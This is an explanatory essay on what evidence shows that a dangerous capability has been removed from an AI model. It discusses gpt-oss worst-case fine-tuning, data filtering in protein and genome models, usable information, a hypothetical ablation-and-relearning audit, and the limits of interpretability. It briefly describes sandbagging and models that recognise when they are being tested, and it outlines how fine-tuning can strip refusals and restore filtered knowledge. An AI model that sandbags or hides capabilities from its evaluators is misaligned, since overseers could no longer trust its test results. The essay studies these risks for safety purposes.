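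A model that fails the exercises may still be able to find real flaws. Goemans and colleagues call the step from failing the exercises to lacking the ability a substitution. They require the developer to state the assumption behind it, which here is that the exercises are representative of real attacks. They also list defeaters, reasons why a claim might not follow from its evidence. For example, evaluators under commercial pressure may pick tasks that the model does badly.

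Treating a low importance score as evidence of inability also substitutes a claim about one input or component that carries a signal for a claim about the signal itself. This assumes that nothing else can supply the signal, which fails if, for example, the model can get it from a near-duplicate input, a proxy or a backup head.

### What developers claimed in 2025 and 2026

When OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, it made an unusually well-tested claim about what the model could not do. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as an attacker with expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They trained the larger model to comply with harmful requests, use a web browser, and do better at biology and hacking. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports its safety advisers'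 conclusion that even this version did not reach "High" capability. In biology, that is the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

The experiment also shows that a low score on the released model would have been weak evidence that the model lacked the capability. The released model scored zero on one set of free-response biology questions because it refused to answer, but after the extra training it beat the human experts.

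OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biosecurity material from the training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without those cuts. After both had learned not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. Other differences between the models may have hidden an effect, but halving redundant data is a weak form of removal because the remaining half may teach the same things.

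Thinking Machines, an American AI company, made a more modest claim for its open-weight model Inkling. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that variants trained to comply with harmful requests gave no help with weapons or hacking beyond what existing open models offered. This claim is about added risk, so it would hold even if Inkling were quite capable, provided that those models were too. The company describes training the variants to comply, while Wallace and colleagues also trained theirs to be more skilled, so the Inkling test is less informative about what a determined attacker could achieve.

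Developers of biological models have relied on filtering training data. Evo 2, a genome model, was trained without viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms such as animals and plants), and ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited such filtering to justify releasing weights. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tests how well the exclusion worked in Evo 2 by fine-tuning the model on the kind of data that was left out and by probing its hidden layers, since its ordinary output might not reveal everything it could do.

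Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained versions of the protein model ESM-2 on filtered and unfiltered data. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, filtering lowered the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations by 0.124 on viral proteins and left it about the same on other proteins. Most of the loss was in one family, the retroviruses. Filtering made almost no difference for the family that includes influenza, so the average loss across viral proteins would be a poor basis for a claim about influenza.

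In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The Next Web reported that OpenAI meanwhile released GPT-5.6-Cyber because it judged that model to be below the "Critical" threshold. After further tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the threshold. Two days later it released Astra with stronger protections, described in its *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI's case for release now relied on controlling the model instead of showing that it lacked the capability. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had predicted this shift for models that crossed dangerous thresholds.

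OpenAI was right to treat "cannot rule out" as a reason for caution. The burden is on the developer to prove that a model lacks an ability, and failing to find the ability does not prove this.

### Six kinds of evidence

Evidence of removal is strong if it would be surprising had the capability survived. Suppose an auditor thinks there is an even chance that some knowledge has gone. A probe then fails, which would happen 95% of the time if the knowledge had gone and 60% of the time if it were only hidden. The auditor's confidence should rise from 50% to just 61%. If the model also relearns the knowledge slowly, and that would happen 90% of the time in the first case and 5% in the second, confidence rises to about 97%. (This treats the two results as independent, given whether the knowledge has gone.)

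The table runs roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it excludes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Low score for one carrier | A large average contribution from that carrier, as the method measures it | Copies, combinations, rare inputs |
| Unchanged output after ablating it | Dependence on that carrier alone, on the inputs tested | Survival of the whole ability through other carriers |
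| Failure after joint removal of all known carriers | Ordinary use of the ability through the parts that remain | Unknown carriers, general damage, facts still in the weights |
| Failure of strong probes of several kinds | Extraction from the activations by readers of those kinds | Other readers, facts the activations do not show |
| Relearning as slow as in a model that never had the knowledge | Hidden knowledge that this kind of training would bring back | Other attacks, information supplied from outside |
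| Failure on the whole task, with tools and context supplied | Useful help to people with those aids | Better aids, more persistent attackers, rare successes |

In the last two rows, slow relearning is evidence that the model lacks knowledge, which is what matters to someone who wants their address forgotten, while failure on the whole task is evidence that it lacks a capability, which matters more for weapons. A model can contain a great deal of information about a dangerous procedure and still be no help in carrying it out, and a model with no such information can be very helpful to someone who has the right documents.

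### Who is trying to read it

Whether a signal can be read from a model depends on the reader. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give the example of coded messages intercepted from an enemy. In Shannon's information theory, the messages contain full information about the enemy's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are useless to anyone else.

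Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a class $V$ of readers, such as all linear classifiers. Let $f[X](Y)$ be the probability that a reader $f$ gives to the right answer $Y$ after seeing $X$. The uncertainty that remains for the best reader in the class is

$$H_V(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in V} E\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big]$$

and the usable information is how much seeing $X$ reduces that uncertainty, compared with seeing nothing ($\varnothing$):

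$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_V(Y \mid X)$$

Suppose two units in a network each hold a random 0 or 1, and the task is to predict their exclusive-or. A linear classifier can do no better than guess, so the units contain 0 bits of usable information for it, but they contain 1 bit for a small neural network. If the next layer computes the exclusive-or and stores it in a single unit, a linear classifier can get the full bit too. Processing can therefore increase usable information, even though it can't increase Shannon information. An attacker who fine-tunes a model may do much the same thing by changing the computation until facts already in the weights reach the output.

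With enough examples, an auditor can measure how much information a given class of readers can extract. Xu and colleagues prove that the error in this estimate shrinks as the sample grows, provided the class is not too complex, but their result doesn't cover readers outside the class. Testing several strong probes widens the class but never covers every possible reader. To do that, an auditor has to show that $X$ and $Y$ are statistically independent, which makes the usable information zero for every class. Filtering achieves this for a fact if the training text contains no trace of it, so a well-filtered model is a good baseline.

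*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the same reasoning to comparisons between networks. A standard comparison unrealistically assumes that the translator between two networks' internal values can be unlimited in complexity, so the paper restricts translators to a chosen class.

### A feature credited with 0.3% of the output

A hypothetical language model with 8 billion parameters can help people troubleshoot a hazardous laboratory procedure. It correctly answers 70% of 500 four-option questions about the procedure. Its developer finds an internal feature that responds to the subject, and an attribution method assigns it 0.3% of the output on those questions. The developer sets the feature to zero, sees that the model's scores do not change, and announces that the capability has been removed.

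The 0.3% score describes one feature. If 40 features carried information about the subject and each received the same score, together they would account for 12% of the output. The developer can claim that this one feature contributes little on average, as measured by this method.

It matters which scores stayed flat after the ablation. If they were scores on general tests, the edit did little harm, but nobody has yet tested the capability. If they included the score on the 500 questions, that is evidence against the claim that the capability was removed, because the model still gets 69.8% of them right. The developer may say that the model doesn't need this feature.

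Two teams now search for related features by different methods. One finds 30 and the other finds 28, with 18 in common, for a total of 40 distinct features. Ablating all 40 together lowers the score to 31%, while ablating 40 comparable features chosen at random lowers it only to 69%. General damage is therefore a poor explanation for the larger drop, and the developer can say that the edited model has lost most of its ability to answer these questions in ordinary use.

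The overlap between the two teams' findings gives a reliable estimate of how many features both missed only if every feature is equally easy to find and the searches are independent. Ecologists count fish in a similar way, by seeing how many of those in a second catch they had already marked in the first. Here the estimate is $30 \times 28 / 18 \approx 47$ features in total, which would leave about seven undiscovered. But if another hundred carriers had a form that neither team's tools could detect, the overlap would be the same and the estimate would still be 47.

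The same problem affects any search for carriers. If 300 randomly chosen questions produce no dangerous answer, the true rate on such questions is probably below 1%, because a higher rate would have produced at least one dangerous answer in at least 95% of samples. A search for carriers gives no such limit because it isn't a random sample. Researchers find only the carriers their methods can detect, so a failed search doesn't limit how many others may exist.

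The developer trains a linear probe, a kernel classifier and a small neural network to pick the right answer from the edited model's activations. The best of the three is right on 28% of the questions, which is within the margin of error of guessing. This result supports the claim that probes of these three kinds, with this much training data, can extract little or nothing. A model edited with RMU would have passed a test like this with linear probes, although people could still get the knowledge out.

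A relearning test compares the edited model with one that never had the knowledge. The comparison model is expensive because somebody has to train it from scratch, as Anthropic did when it trained pairs of models with and without hazardous data. Suppose the comparison model needs 400 million tokens of text on the subject to reach 65%, and the edited model needs 4 million. Then the claim of removal is false. Ablating the features blocked the route by which the facts reached the output, but left the facts in the weights. The developer can claim only to have added a barrier, which can be overcome with 1% of the training needed to teach the subject from scratch.

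The developer gives up on the edit and considers releasing the filtered comparison model instead. Testers attempt a complete, harmless procedure of similar difficulty 100 times in each of three conditions, always with a search engine and the relevant papers. They succeed 20 times without a model, 57 times with the filtered model and 64 times with the original. The filtered model nearly triples the success rate despite lacking the knowledge, because it can use the papers. O'Brien and colleagues found the same when they put abstracts in the prompt. The developer can claim to have kept the knowledge out of the weights, but not to have removed the capability.

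Even if the testers had failed all 100 times, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%, and an attacker who can try a thousand times might succeed about thirty times. The testers also have to elicit the model's best performance. Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to keep improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until further effort brings little gain, and to check for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly. In 2024 they thought models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, but the check is more important for models that can recognise when they are being tested.

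### Can looking inside a model establish absence?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that if researchers could look inside models, they might be able to characterise what dangerous knowledge the models have. Interpretability is the study of how models work internally. A tool that reliably characterised this knowledge would make the search for carriers involve much less guesswork.

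Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once believed that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda doubts that it can provide them. The post is about deception, but showing that a capability has been removed is difficult for the same reason. Researchers can find evidence for or against a hypothesis, Nanda writes, but proving that no deceptive mechanism exists "seems incredibly hard" because they may have missed it. Models store many concepts in overlapping sets of neurons, and the tools that separate those concepts make errors. Nanda asks whether one would have to understand 90% of a model or 99.99%. In the invented example, a tool that explained 99% of the output would leave 1% unexplained, more than three times the share credited to the feature.

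One reader replied that anyone who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part. This would remove the unknown carriers without anyone having to find them. Another reader objected that no explanation so far accounts for more than about 20% to 50% of even the small parts of models it covers. Deleting everything researchers do not understand would therefore, for now, destroy most of a model's usefulness.

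Clymer and colleagues reach a similar judgement about safety cases. They think an interpretability argument could be strong in principle, but that the tools may not be precise enough to show that a model contains no dangerous reasoning. They rate unlearning as moderate evidence at best, partly because many ways of causing harm, such as persuading people, do not depend on specific facts.

Despite this, Nanda has not given up on the field. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda describes becoming "a big convert to probes" and wanting a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains why the team stopped trying to understand models completely and turned to methods it can test on practical tasks. One example is how Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its recognition that it was being tested.

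A portfolio of methods helps only if the methods make different mistakes. Two checks that each miss 10% of dangerous models will both miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but the second check adds nothing if it misses the same models as the first. Nanda values interpretability partly because its errors may differ from those of behavioural tests. A low attribution score and an ablation that shows no effect hardly count as two pieces of evidence by this standard, since both concern the same feature and a single backup carrier of the signal would explain both.

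The doubts also matter more when a search finds nothing. If an auditor finds a working carrier of the capability after a developer has claimed to remove it, the claim is refuted, however crude the tool, but the auditor learns much less from finding nothing. Interpretability can therefore be very useful for checking a developer's claim, even if it can never prove one.

### When users can change the weights

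A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, withdraw access and correct a safety case that proves wrong. For such a release, it may be enough to show that the model fails the whole task through the interface users have, even if some knowledge stays hidden in the weights. Thinking Machines describes a stage between this and releasing the weights, in which customers can train a model that stays on the company's servers. Those customers can attempt the relearning attack, but the company can monitor them and cut them off.

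A developer cannot take back model weights once the public has downloaded them. Goemans and colleagues conclude that a safety case for an open model needs more foresight, because it must also hold against methods and tools invented after release. The developer should assume that users will remove refusals, switch off external filters, train the model on the missing material and give it documents, all at once. Some attackers may also have better data than the evaluators, such as a state's private collection of software flaws, which is another reason for a wide safety margin.

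For models with open weights, even true removal of a capability may offer little protection. The filtered protein models had never seen the viral sequences, so they had no hidden capability to recover. Yet Maiwald and colleagues restored the lost performance by training on those sequences, which took between $47 and $79 of computing in the most expensive case. The cost rose with model size, and these models are small by the standards of language models. The attack also requires the missing data, which is easy to get for viral proteins.

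Training the invented language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so 400 million tokens and 8 billion parameters require about $1.9 \times 10^{19}$ operations, or about $63 at the rate Maiwald and colleagues used. Relearning the hidden knowledge in the edited model would cost about 63 cents. The hundredfold difference is good evidence about which model still had the knowledge, but almost any attacker who could pay 63 cents could also pay $63. The remaining protection comes from the difficulty of collecting 400 million tokens of hazardous text and knowing how to train on it, and the developer would have to provide separate evidence for that.
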